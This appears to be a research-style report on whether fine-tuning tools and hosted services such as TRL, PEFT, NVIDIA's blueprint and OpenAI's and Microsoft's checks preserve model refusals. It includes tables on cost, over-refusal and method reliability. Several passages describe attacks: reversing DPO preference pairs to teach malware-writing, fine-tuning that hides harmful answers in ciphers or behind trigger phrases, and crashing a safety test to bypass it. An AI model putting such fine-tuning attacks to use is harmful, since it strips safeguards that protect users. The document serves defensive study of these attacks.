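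Hugging Face announced plans for automatic warnings about training problems when it released TRL 1.0 in March 2026. Its three examples are warnings about unused graphics memory, rewards that hardly vary and updates that change the model too abruptly. It also wants TRL to detect when a model is "drifting off-distribution", meaning its outputs are moving away from the kind of text it produced at first. Hugging Face doesn't mention a warning for when a model stops refusing harmful requests, though one would fit this plan.

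### The papers that TRL implements

Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists the research that TRL supports, usually with the settings needed to reproduce each paper. It has 72 entries:

| Type of method | Entries |
|---|---|
| Learning from preferences between answers | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning from scored answers | 25 |
| Distillation, in which a model imitates a teacher model | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5 |
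| Training reward models, which score answers | 3 |
| LoRA variants and training on several processors | 3 |

None of the 72 has the stated aim of preserving refusals during fine-tuning. Two mention harmlessness. One describes how DeepSeek trained its R1 model, rewarding both helpfulness and harmlessness in the last stage. The other describes a variant of preference training, discussed below, that improved harmlessness along with coherence and several other qualities.

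Some of the entries resemble safety methods. BEMA, for example, keeps a moving average of the weights, and a user can switch it on by adding one callback. Kim and colleagues used a moving average to preserve refusals, reasoning that it holds the model near its starting point. An ordinary moving average lags behind the latest weights, and BEMA corrects for that lag to make training more stable and efficient. The correction may stop the average from holding the model near its starting point, so BEMA can't count as a safety method until someone tests whether it preserves refusals.

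On-policy distillation comes closer to a repair. The model being trained (the student) writes its own answers, and the trainer moves the student's probability for each token towards that of a teacher model. Hugging Face notes that this can restore general abilities that a model lost in supervised fine-tuning. If the teacher were the original aligned model and the prompts were harmful requests, this should also train the student to refuse again. Hugging Face does not suggest this use, and the user would need to find the prompts and load a second model. A related experimental trainer, for self-distilled fine-tuning, can use the student's initial version as the teacher, but the dataset has to include extra information for the teacher, such as an example answer.

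TRL's reinforcement-learning trainers can also add a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it was before training. This resembles the methods in the previous section that keep a model close to its original behaviour. In GRPO, the most common reinforcement-learning method in the index, the penalty applies only if the user sets β above zero. Four of the GRPO recipes in the index set β to 0.001, and six explicitly set it to zero. The penalty might protect refusals, but many researchers who want the best results on mathematics or code leave it off.

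### Is preference training a safety method?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes it harder to count safety methods. Each training example has a prompt *x*, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

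where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the previous section. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable than it was under the reference model, and the rejected answer less probable.

Suppose a DPO training pair has a prompt that asks for malware, a refusal as the preferred answer and working code as the rejected answer. At the start, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training makes the refusal ten times more probable and the code ten times less probable, the loss at β = 0.1 falls to about 0.49. DPO on such pairs directly trains the model to refuse. If someone swaps the two answers, DPO is just as efficient at training the model to write malware.

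DPO's effect on safety depends on the preference data. TRL's basic DPO example uses UltraFeedback, which ranks answers by general quality, and its command-line example uses preferences over Capybara conversations. A user who wants to restore refusals has to find or write preference pairs about harmful requests. A company that runs DPO on good and bad customer-service replies gets no direct protection against harmful requests, because its pairs don't include any.

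The reference model doesn't remove this problem, because it limits how far the model moves on the answers in the dataset and can itself change during training. With the settings TRL gives for Trust Region DPO, the variant that improved harmlessness, the trainer replaces the reference every 512 steps with a mixture of 60% current model and 40% old reference. After five updates, the original reference's direct share is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If the original reference was the aligned model, the trainer is then comparing the new model almost entirely with versions it has already changed.

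The number of tools that ship a safety method depends heavily on whether DPO counts as one. In March 2026, five of the nine tools in a comparison by Hugging Face offered DPO, so a generous count would include most of them. A stricter count would include a method only if the tool supplied safety data or at least presented the method as a way to preserve safety. DPO in TRL does not meet that standard, because it is a built-in option for preference training that a careful user can apply to safety.

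Mixing refusals into the training data needs no new software, but here too, careless users benefit only if the library or its examples add the refusals.

### PEFT's protections against forgetting

PEFT's tools for reducing forgetting are relevant to safety because forgetting is one possible cause of safety drift, though safety is not their purpose. The PEFT 0.20.0 manual describes several of these tools on its page about LoRA (Hu et al.), and users have to turn each one on.

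CorDA changes the starting values of the LoRA matrices. In its "knowledge-preserved" mode, the user runs a sample of text through the model. PEFT records how the inputs to each layer vary together, then chooses starting values meant to protect the world knowledge that the sample represents. SaLoRA also uses a sample, made up of harmful prompts and safe responses, but its fixed module blocks changes throughout training. A user could give CorDA the same sample, but it is an open question whether protective starting values alone would preserve the refusals.

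KappaTune chooses which weight matrices to train by their condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which measures how unevenly a matrix stretches its inputs. A matrix that stretches inputs tenfold in its strongest direction and twofold in its weakest has a condition number of 5. KappaTune trains the matrices with the lowest values, because these should absorb new information most easily, and leaves the more specialised ones unchanged. This would protect refusals only if they depended mainly on the specialised matrices, and KappaTune doesn't test whether they do.

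MiCA trains only the directions that each original weight matrix uses least. PEFT's developers recommend applying it to a base model and doing the chat training afterwards, so it doesn't help someone who starts from a model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests.

Another option, OSF, modifies the original weight matrices instead of adding new ones. According to the code change's description on SemanticDiff, a code review site, OSF freezes the most important directions of each matrix and trains only the rest. New updates are therefore at right angles to the directions the model relied on before. Its developers wrote it for continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another.

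PEFT can also repair a LoRA update after training. Some researchers argue that LoRA adds "intruder dimensions", directions very unlike those in the original weights, and that these cause forgetting. The function `reduce_intruder_dimension` copies the finished update and weakens these directions in the copy. The user sets the strength of the repair, which is 0.75 in the manual's example. PEFT's developers warn that a repair always removes some of what the model learned for its new task, and they advise users to measure the effect with a benchmark.

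This method is very similar in form to Safe LoRA. Both remove part of a finished LoRA update and need no data or further training. Hsu and colleagues describe Safe LoRA as a "one-liner patch", but they released it in a separate IBM repository, so it counts as paper code. Unlike this method, Safe LoRA also needs the base model. Even so, PEFT's maintainers have accepted a repair of the same general kind, so they evidently don't object to editing finished updates as such.

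### NVIDIA's safety recipe

NVIDIA went further than adding a loss function or a repair. NVIDIA offered a recipe to companies that wanted to use open-weight models but worried that the models did not match their own safety policies. NVIDIA's *Safety for Agentic AI* presents it as a "blueprint", a worked example that customers can download and adapt, with four steps:

1. The user tests the model for harmful content, for resistance to attack and for accuracy. Other language models judge whether its answers are safe, and an open-source scanner called garak tries prompts designed to get round its restrictions.
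2. The user trains the model on a blend of four datasets. The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with NeMo RL, NVIDIA's library for this stage. The user then repeats the tests, including those for accuracy.
3. The user packages the model as a NIM, NVIDIA's standard container for running models on a server.
4. A separate program, NeMo Guardrails, filters requests and answers while the model is in use.

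The second step uses "on-policy" training data, meaning answers written by the model itself or by a closely related model trained to behave the same way. The model was already fairly likely to produce these answers, so learning them should disturb its other behaviour less than learning answers in an unfamiliar style.

NVIDIA reports that the recipe raised the content safety score from 88% to 94% and the security score from 56% to 63%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. If the content safety score is the share of answers that the judges rated safe, the recipe halved the share of unsafe ones. The security score is the percentage of garak's tests on which the model does better than average, not the percentage of attacks it resisted.

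These results don't show that the recipe prevents safety drift, because NVIDIA only compared an open-weight model before and after the safety training. It did not first fine-tune the model on customer-service conversations or medical notes and then measure how much safety the recipe restored. A customer could run the recipe after such fine-tuning and use the repeated tests to check whether it had worked.

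NVIDIA's recipe also needs much more hardware than a typical first fine-tuning run. Its minimum requirements include eight H100 or A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, 128 GB of system memory and 300 GB of storage. By contrast, Hugging Face describes TRL as usable on a single GPU. Someone adapting a small model at home is unlikely to run NVIDIA's recipe, but a smaller version, with some safety data and a test before and after training, would need much less.

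NVIDIA published the recipe as a notebook with its own repository. A user who installs NeMo RL and starts an ordinary fine-tuning run doesn't get the safety datasets or tests. On the five-level scale, the recipe is a documented example. It is unusually complete, covering testing, data, training and filtering, but users have to know about it and choose to follow it.

Few people seem to have done so. In spring 2026, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded 39 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) and 9 forks (users' own copies) for the repository. TRL had about 17,800 stars at the end of March. Stars are a poor measure of use, particularly for a product aimed at companies, which may download code without starring it. The last repository change in the index was on 27 January 2026, and NVIDIA updated its description of the blueprint on 17 February. NVIDIA has since marked the blueprint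 as deprecated, without giving a date or a reason. The notice covers the whole blueprint, so it isn't evidence that the training method failed, but it does mean that NVIDIA no longer recommends the most complete safety workflow from a major supplier.

### Axolotl, Unsloth, LLaMA-Factory and torchtune

The comparison that Hugging Face published with TRL 1.0 covers nine tools and has rows for training methods, LoRA support, hardware needs, stability and downloads, among other things, but none for safety. Hugging Face wrote it to explain where TRL fits, so the omission is better evidence of what TRL's maintainers expect users to compare than of what the other tools contain.

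The comparison omits Axolotl and Unsloth because they build on TRL. Their users may be able to use DPO and other TRL features, but TRL has no dedicated safety method. Either tool could still have added one of its own.

LLaMA-Factory, the most starred tool in the comparison with about 69,000 stars, offers DPO and two other preference methods through TRL. Its ordinary supervised training doesn't prevent safety drift, since Wang and colleagues used LLaMA-Factory to produce it. Torchtune, a fine-tuning library built on PyTorch, has supervised training, distillation and DPO. Its latest release was already eleven months old in March 2026, so a newly accepted method might have taken a long time to reach people who install official releases.

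SafeTune, a specialist library from Seth and colleagues, has the broadest collection of safety methods. It includes them as built-in options, but only someone who already worries about safety drift would install it, so the careless user of TRL or LLaMA-Factory never encounters them.

In the table, "not established" means that the available comparison doesn't settle whether the tool has a safety method.

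| Library or project | Version or date | Closest feature | Adoption level of a dedicated safety method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Trainer 1.12.0; index after 1.10.0 | DPO, distillation, penalty for leaving the reference model | None found | Trainer manual and paper index |
| PEFT | 0.20.0 | CorDA, KappaTune, repair of intruder dimensions | None found | LoRA manual page |
| Axolotl | March 2026 | Features of TRL | Not established | TRL 1.0 announcement |
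| Unsloth | March 2026 | Features of TRL | Not established | TRL 1.0 announcement |
| LLaMA-Factory | March 2026 | DPO and related methods through TRL | Not established | Comparison in the TRL 1.0 announcement |
| torchtune | March 2026 | DPO, distillation | Not established | Comparison in the TRL 1.0 announcement |
| NVIDIA NeMo | Blueprint updated February 2026, since deprecated | Four-step safety recipe | Documented example | NVIDIA's blueprint pages |
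| SafeTune | 2026 | Many safety methods | Built-in option, in a specialist library | Paper by Seth and colleagues |
| Safe LoRA | 2024 | Repair of finished LoRA updates | Paper code | Paper by Hsu and colleagues |

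## What safety checks do hosted fine-tuning services run by default?

OpenAI and Microsoft check every fine-tuning job twice, and customers can't turn either check off. Before training, both companies screen the customer's data for harmful content. After training, they test the new model and refuse to deploy it if it gives too many harmful answers. Enforced checks like these are the highest of the five levels of adoption. OpenAI is closing its self-serve platform, though, and will accept no new fine-tuning jobs after 6 January 2027.

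### One job on OpenAI's service

OpenAI customers start a fine-tuning job by uploading a file of at least ten examples and choosing a model. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it announced that it passed all training data through its Moderation API, a public service that flags harmful text, and through a second system powered by GPT-4. These checks were meant to preserve the original model's safety features. A job fails if its file contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies, according to the error message that a customer posted in the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*.

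If the file passes, training begins. One customer published the log of a February 2026 job in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. The service validated the files in seven seconds and trained GPT-4.1 mini for 47 minutes. It created the new model and immediately began "evaluating model against our usage policies".

The second check is this evaluation, which covers 13 categories of harm, each with its own pass threshold, according to OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. If too many test examples fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. The guide does not give the thresholds, the number of test examples or the grading method. The evaluation's name in the log, `refusals_v3`, suggests that it measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

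A model can pass the test and still be less safe than it was before fine-tuning. If the threshold for a category allowed 5% of the examples to fail, a model whose failure rate rose from 0% to 4% would pass. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations too. It also checks models after release. In *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI reported that it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them.

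OpenAI blocks an unsafe model but leaves the customer to fix it. Its guide suggests retraining with the failed categories in mind and looking for areas that need more training data. The obvious data to add are harmful requests paired with refusals, the simplest of the safety methods described earlier. A commenter on the February thread warned that the file screen can reject such examples because of the requests they contain. If so, the file screen would make it harder for customers to fix a model that failed the safety check. This warning comes from a single user, and in 2023 the screen accepted Qi and colleagues' mixed file of refusals and harmful answers, but several customers have since reported stricter screening for newer models.

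### Microsoft's version

Microsoft runs two safety checks of its own when customers fine-tune OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud service. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, describes both. Before training, the service looks for harmful content in the data. If it finds any above a set level of severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message listing the types of harm. After training, the service simulates conversations with the new model and measures how often its answers are harmful. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check. It keeps only the verdict on whether the model can be deployed.

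Microsoft's page lists four categories of harm, which cover less ground than OpenAI's 13:

| Subject | OpenAI's categories | Microsoft's category |
|---|---|---|
| Hatred and harassment | hate; hate/threatening; harassment/threatening | hate and fairness |
| Violence | violence | violence |
| Self-harm | self-harm/instructions; self-harm/intent | self-harm |
| Sexual content | sexual; sexual/minors | sexual |
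| Help with illicit acts | illicit | none |
| Ideology | propaganda | none |
| Sensitive data | sensitive; highly-sensitive | none |
| Advice that violates company policy | advice | none |

The missing categories matter for careless users because, in Qi and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety most on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. None of these fits naturally into Microsoft's four categories, so a model could become more willing to help with fraud and still pass. OpenAI's "illicit" category covers instructions for illicit acts, which should include at least fraud.

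Microsoft sets the screening thresholds, and they don't change when a customer has permission to loosen the filters on a deployed model. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described an organisation with that permission whose fine-tuning job failed because the screen flagged 70 examples as violent. The organisation needed those examples to build a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories. According to the error message, they were in the validation file, which is normally used to measure the model's progress, not to train it.

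### Amazon and Thinking Machines Lab

According to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), organisations with an approved business reason can adjust how two Nova models moderate content related to safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. Other controls, including those that protect children and privacy, stay fixed for everyone. An arrangement like this could help a customer such as Ayala's organisation, but it governs content moderation, not the testing of fine-tuned models before release.

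Thinking Machines Lab runs Tinker, a hosted service for fine-tuning open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama with LoRA. Tinker gives customers much more control than OpenAI or Microsoft does. Customers write the training loop and supply the loss function, and Tinker does the computation on its own machines. Thinking Machines Lab says customers can also download the trained weights and run them elsewhere.

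Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) mentions no test that a fine-tuned model must pass. The company reserves the right "(but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' data and use of the service, by automated or manual review, so it may review a good deal in practice but does not promise any particular check. Customers are responsible for their datasets, and the company accepts no liability to them for the models they create.

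The company also releases an open-weight model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids users to disable or remove the model's safeguards in order to produce prohibited content. This rule gives the company contractual grounds to act against a deliberate attacker, but a careless user whose training data unintentionally weaken the model's refusals would get no warning from it. The company treats safety training that survives later tampering as an unsolved technical problem, and its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists this among its research topics.

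### Clean files rejected, and harmful ones accepted

Customers' complaints show several ways enforced checks go wrong, but not how often, because people rarely write to a forum about a job that went smoothly and outsiders can't inspect the files.

Many of the complaints concern data that looked clean to the customer. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, from October 2025, a customer ran every example through OpenAI's public Moderation API at a very strict setting, and it flagged nothing. The file screen still rejected the file for GPT-4.1 mini, although the same file had passed for GPT-3.5. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, another customer removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the public tool flagged, but was still blocked. The public tool therefore seems to be an unreliable guide to what the private screen will reject, even though OpenAI's support staff recommended it for checking files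 in advance.

The same thread began with an academic who wanted to train GPT-4o mini to classify political texts, some of them crude. The screen rejected the data and later rejected a public research benchmark of political posts. The error message did not identify the offending lines, and support staff suggested removing problematic examples. The academic replied that this would make the results impossible to compare with earlier ones. Others on the thread resorted to splitting their files and submitting each piece to see which would fail.

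Microsoft's customers have had similar trouble. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reported that Microsoft's screen rejected a file for violence without identifying the lines responsible. Some of the data came from films and television. Cohen filtered the file with OpenAI's moderation API, but Microsoft's screen rejected it again.

The results can also be inconsistent. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, from July 2025, a customer started two jobs at the same time with the same data, except that one labelled its instructions "system" and the other "developer". One finished and the screen blocked the other. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, from October 2025, a customer repeated an earlier job with the same dataset, settings and random seed, but the new model failed the safety test that the first had passed. According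 to a reply on the thread, OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again, which suggests a fault in the service.

Even a test that works properly will block some acceptable models, and each added category gives them another chance to fail. If an acceptable model had an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing each of 13 categories, it would fail at least one about 12% of the time (1 − 0.99¹³). OpenAI has not published its actual error rates.

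The test itself sometimes breaks down. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, several customers reported errors from it in October 2025. In the February 2026 log, the service tried the test three times, hit an internal error each time and marked the whole job as failed. *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* reports that the fault returned in May, when three of the poster's fine-tuning jobs failed across two models. Blocking the model when the test can't run is cautious, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the test by crashing it, but it also means that an outage stops customers whose data are harmless.

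A false alarm delays the customer but may not cost them money. In May 2026 a customer asked *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* after OpenAI's service flagged a model for harassment. The customer wrote that the training data described a programming language. OpenAI's automated support replied that there had been no charge because the job had failed.

The checks also miss deliberate attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used OpenAI's service to train models with eight known attacks, all of which got past the existing defences. Some hid harmful answers in a cipher, and others made the model misbehave only after a trigger phrase. The researchers then built an AI auditor that could read the training data and question the model before and after training. It caught 56.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%,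 though that rate was estimated from only 100 audits of five harmless models. When the auditor could only ask the model a fixed set of 330 harmful questions, it caught 19.4%. Qi and colleagues' experiment with nonsense words had already shown that a standard test after training misses hidden behaviour in the same way. Such a test should work better for careless users, who don't hide anything, but Egler and colleagues found that subtle, unintended loss of safety was still hard to judge.

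### Why a hosted service can enforce a check

OpenAI and Microsoft can enforce their checks because they keep the weights. Customers can use a fine-tuned model only through the company's servers, so they can't use it if the company refuses to deploy it. With a self-run tool, the user already has the finished weights on disk when any test begins.

Microsoft also pays for the safety evaluation and doesn't charge for the training when a model fails, so its customers have less to lose from the check than if they were paying for it. Someone who runs a safety evaluation on a rented GPU pays for every extra minute and so has a reason to skip it.

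A hosted service also has its own reasons to want the check. The fine-tuned model runs on the service's machines and usually carries its brand, so a harmful answer can damage the service's reputation. By contrast, the maintainers of an open-source library may never learn that a particular fine-tuned model exists.

Tinker shows that who holds the weights matters more than who runs the training. Thinking Machines Lab, which runs this hosted service, could test each model for safety and withhold the weights of any that failed. But once a customer had downloaded a model that passed, nothing would stop them from training it further on their own hardware. Testing before download would still warn careless users.

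### The closure of OpenAI's platform

OpenAI is withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning in stages. The dates below come from its *Deprecations* page and a November 2026 update by the company.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run fine-tuning can't create jobs |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't create jobs |
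| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can't create new jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | Shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, including fine-tuned versions |

In an email that a customer posted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, OpenAI promised customers that their fine-tuned models would keep working until it retired the base models. A customer who fine-tunes a GPT-4.1 model in the first week of January 2027 will therefore be able to use it for little more than a week. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its notices and doesn't connect it with safety. The customer who posted the email guessed that the company wanted to save money.

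There seem to be no public figures on how many customers this affects or where they are going. Customers can keep their training data but not their models, because OpenAI never released the weights. Anyone who wants to continue fine-tuning has to train a new model elsewhere, and how much that model is checked will depend on where they train it.

OpenAI recommends switching to its newer general models, for example from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6 Luna. Customers who switch and use only prompts avoid safety drift from fine-tuning.

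Microsoft's service is the closest substitute for OpenAI's, and its checks are also compulsory. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) invited new customers to bring their data and existing OpenAI code, but the deadline to start fine-tuning those two models was 31 March, five weeks before OpenAI announced the closure of its own service. The post sets no such deadline for GPT-4.1 and allows customers to use a fine-tuned version for a year after training ends. By May 2026, Microsoft (2026) was also offering reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, with restricted access.

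Other customers may move to open-weight models, through a service such as Tinker or on their own machines with TRL, Axolotl or Unsloth. A company that trains on its own machines can use the same file it used to send to OpenAI, but no one will screen the file, or block the model if it has stopped refusing harmful requests.

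## What do the methods cost, and how reliably do they work?

A company that fine-tunes models on its own machines has to pay for any safety method itself. Some methods take little time. A repair after training can take seconds, and mixing refusals into the data adds about 5% to the training time. Whether a method will work is much harder to predict. Researchers who tested the same method on different models have found anything from nearly complete protection to almost none. Doubt about the benefit therefore explains low adoption better than expense does.

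### Time and memory

The total time for a fine-tuning job with a safety method is

$$T_{\text{total}} = m\,T_{\text{train}} + S + E$$

Here $T_{\text{train}}$ is the time ordinary training takes, and $m$ is a multiplier that accounts for extra training steps or extra work in each step. $S$ is the time for preparation and any repair afterwards, and $E$ is the time for a safety test.

Alssum and colleagues added safety examples equal to 5% of the user's data, which would lengthen a ten-hour LoRA job to about 10.5 hours if those examples are as long as the others. Vaccine and A-GEM compute two gradients at each step, so the same job would take about 20 hours if both gradients use equally large batches. A repair doesn't lengthen training. Three repairs that Seth and colleagues timed on a medical model with 3 billion parameters took between 2.9 and 16.6 seconds.

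Seth and colleagues' safety test has 4,015 harmful prompts and 1,320 harmless ones that sound alarming. The table's estimates are based on an assumed one second to generate and grade each answer, or about an hour and a half for the whole test. They also include an assumed half hour to collect and format safety data, and 15 minutes to download and load the extra models for a repair.

| Ten-hour LoRA job | Training | Preparation and repair (assumed) | Safety test (assumed speed) | Total |
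|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no test | 10 h | none | none | 10 h |
| Ordinary, with test | 10 h | none | 1.5 h | 11.5 h |
| Mixing in 5% safety data | 10.5 h | 0.5 h | 1.5 h | 12.5 h |
| Two gradients per step | 20 h | 0.5 h | 1.5 h | 22 h |
| Repair after training | 10 h | 0.25 h | 1.5 h | 11.75 h |

Assuming a rented GPU costs $2 an hour, the user pays an extra $5 for mixing plus a test, $3.50 for a repair plus a test, and $24 for the two-gradient method. The test is the largest extra cost for both mixing and repair. A shorter test of 440 prompts would take about seven minutes at the same speed.

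Many methods fall between these cases. If A-GEM uses a safety batch a quarter of the size of the user's batch, *m* is about 1.25. Learning without forgetting also runs each example through the original model, but doesn't compute a gradient for that pass. With LoRA, running an example through the model and computing the gradient take roughly equal time, so *m* should be about 1.5.

The extra time a method takes also depends on when the user discovers the problem. Someone who finds only after training that the model has stopped refusing must train again to use any method that acts during training. Data mixing then adds 10.5 hours instead of half an hour, while a repair still takes seconds.

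Memory is a minor obstacle for most of these methods. Weight averaging needs a second copy of the trained parameters, which takes about 34 megabytes for LoRA at rank 8 on 128 square matrices of width 4,096. Dark experience replay has to store the aligned model's scores. These take up 1.6 gigabytes for 250 answers of 100 tokens (an assumed length), with 32,000 scores per token (the size of Llama 2's vocabulary) and two bytes per score. For Safe LoRA, the base and aligned models take up about 16 gigabytes of disk space each if they have 8 billion parameters. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* used a single 80-gigabyte GPU for all its LoRA and Safe LoRA experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

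Data mixing, weight averaging and repairs need too little extra compute and memory for that alone to explain why libraries leave them out. TRL already includes reinforcement-learning trainers, which need far more compute because they generate answers throughout training. Vaccine and A-GEM double the training time, which is a good reason not to make either a default, but a library could still offer them as options.

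### Lost ability and needless refusals

A method can also reduce the benefit of fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues measured this on Llama-2-7B. They aligned the base model themselves with 10,000 examples, then used LoRA to train it on 5,000 examples of school mathematics. In a second version, 10% of the training examples were harmful. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered, averaged over three benchmarks, and the share of mathematics problems it solved.

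| Method | Harmful answers, clean data | Maths solved, clean data | Harmful answers, 10% harmful data | Maths solved, 10% harmful data | Over-refusal, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 76.7% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Mixing in refusals | – | – | 5.8% | 21.4% | – |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 2.3% | 20.8% | 14.4% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 16.6% | 20.6% | – |
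| Lisa | 0% | 19.6% | 1.8% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.7% | 20.4% | 3.0% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | – | – | – |
| Safe LoRA | – | – | 24.4% | 23.0% | – |

Most of the losses in mathematics are small. On clean data, the model solved 14 fewer of the 500 test problems with dark experience replay and 26 fewer with Lisa. On a coding test of 164 problems, the model lost three correct answers with dark experience replay. Elastic weight consolidation reduced the coding score much more, from 20.7% to 8.5%, even though it had barely protected the mathematics model.

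Some methods lower task scores more on other models than the Llama-2 results would suggest. When Alssum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on mathematics, learning without forgetting cut the score from 49.8% to 36.6%. On Gemma-2B, Lisa cut it from 30.4% to 21.0%, while dark experience replay raised it slightly.

Over-refusal is a more serious drawback. Alssum and colleagues measured it with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Across the three training tasks, models trained with Lisa refused 8.5% to 23.5% of these prompts, and those trained with dark experience replay refused 8.9% to 16.1%, compared with about 1% for ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary questions would trigger far fewer refusals, but a pharmacy's chatbot gets many questions about overdoses. Customers would tell the pharmacy about needless refusals, but it might never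 learn that the model had become willing to help with fraud.

The 1% baseline is partly misleading, because a model that has lost most of its refusals will rarely refuse harmless requests. Alssum and colleagues' comparison does not include the aligned model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the over-refusal the methods added and how much they preserved.

Learning without forgetting seems to avoid the problem, with an over-refusal rate of 3.0% or less. But its rates of harmful answers are identical to the decimal with and without harmful training data on all three tasks, so one set of figures may be a copying error. When 20% of the training data was harmful, its rate rose to 55.6%.

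How much task accuracy Safe LoRA loses depends heavily on the model and the training settings. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* compares it with plain LoRA on tasks whose answers a program can check. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful answers.

| Model and task | Plain LoRA, most accurate version | Safe LoRA, safest version | Safe LoRA, most accurate version |
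|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 55.4% / 10.8% | 46.3% / 6.0% | 47.4% / 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.5% / 6.9% | 49.7% / 2.5% | 67.8% / 3.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 72.8% / 8.5% | 78.1% / 6.6% | 79.1% / 6.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7% / 5.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% | 75.9% / 9.7% |

For the larger Llama model on mathematics, one version of Safe LoRA lowered accuracy by 19 points and another by less than one point, and both at least halved the harmful answers. A user could get most of the benefit with little loss of accuracy, but only after trying several settings and testing each for both accuracy and safety. On Qwen3-8B, the method made the science model less accurate and less safe. Even these results slightly overstate Safe LoRA's performance, because the researchers picked its safest version after seeing the safety scores but picked plain LoRA's version for accuracy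 alone.

### One method, several verdicts

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues found in *Antidote* (2024) that a high learning rate or many passes over the data could defeat the existing defences against harmful training data. Their own method is applied after training, whatever the settings were, and removes the weights that seem most responsible for harmful answers.

Later tests found that the warning was justified and that Antidote was unreliable too. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested a range of attacks and defences on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They applied Antidote to five models that an attacker had trained to answer harmful requests containing a trigger phrase. One Llama chat model answered 84% of such requests before Antidote and 44% after. The corresponding base model became less safe. It went from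 answering 64% of these requests to 98%, and from 4% to 88% of harmful requests without the trigger. Antidote was not designed for hidden triggers, but because it can make a model this much less safe, the model needs to be tested after every use.

Lisa's results vary the most. Alssum and colleagues found that it reduced harmful answers from 76.7% to 1.8% when 10% of the data in the mathematics task was harmful. When Li, Liu and colleagues mixed 200 harmful examples into training data for classifying film reviews, Lisa reduced harmful outputs only from 89.0% to 78.5% on a Llama chat model and from 90.0% to 77.5% on a Qwen model. Li, Liu and colleagues trained for 20 passes and Alssum and colleagues for three, which fits the warning in *Antidote*. But the experiments also used different models and safety data, so the number of passes may not be the cause.

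Another reason to distrust the poor result is that the training may have gone wrong. Li, Liu and colleagues' models had to label film reviews as positive or negative, and they scored between 52% and 56% with or without Lisa, about what guessing would achieve. Alssum and colleagues' models scored about 95% on the same task. If Li, Liu and colleagues' models never learned the task, the experiment can't show how Lisa performs in a successful run.

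Seth and colleagues also found that Lisa barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and failed to carry over to other model families. The same was true of six other training methods they tested, and none of the seven had an average refusal rate above 22%. Two independent groups have now failed to reproduce Lisa's strong protection, though the fault could lie in the method, the settings or the new code.

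Li, Liu and colleagues trained a Llama chat model on 5,000 harmless Alpaca examples, after which it refused 99% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95% with plain LoRA. The original model had refused only 82%, so there was no loss of refusals for SaLoRA to prevent. When 5% of the data was harmful, SaLoRA reduced harmful answers from 96% to 84%. The experiment shows that SaLoRA does little against an attacker, but it didn't test whether SaLoRA helps a careless user whose model would otherwise lose its refusals.

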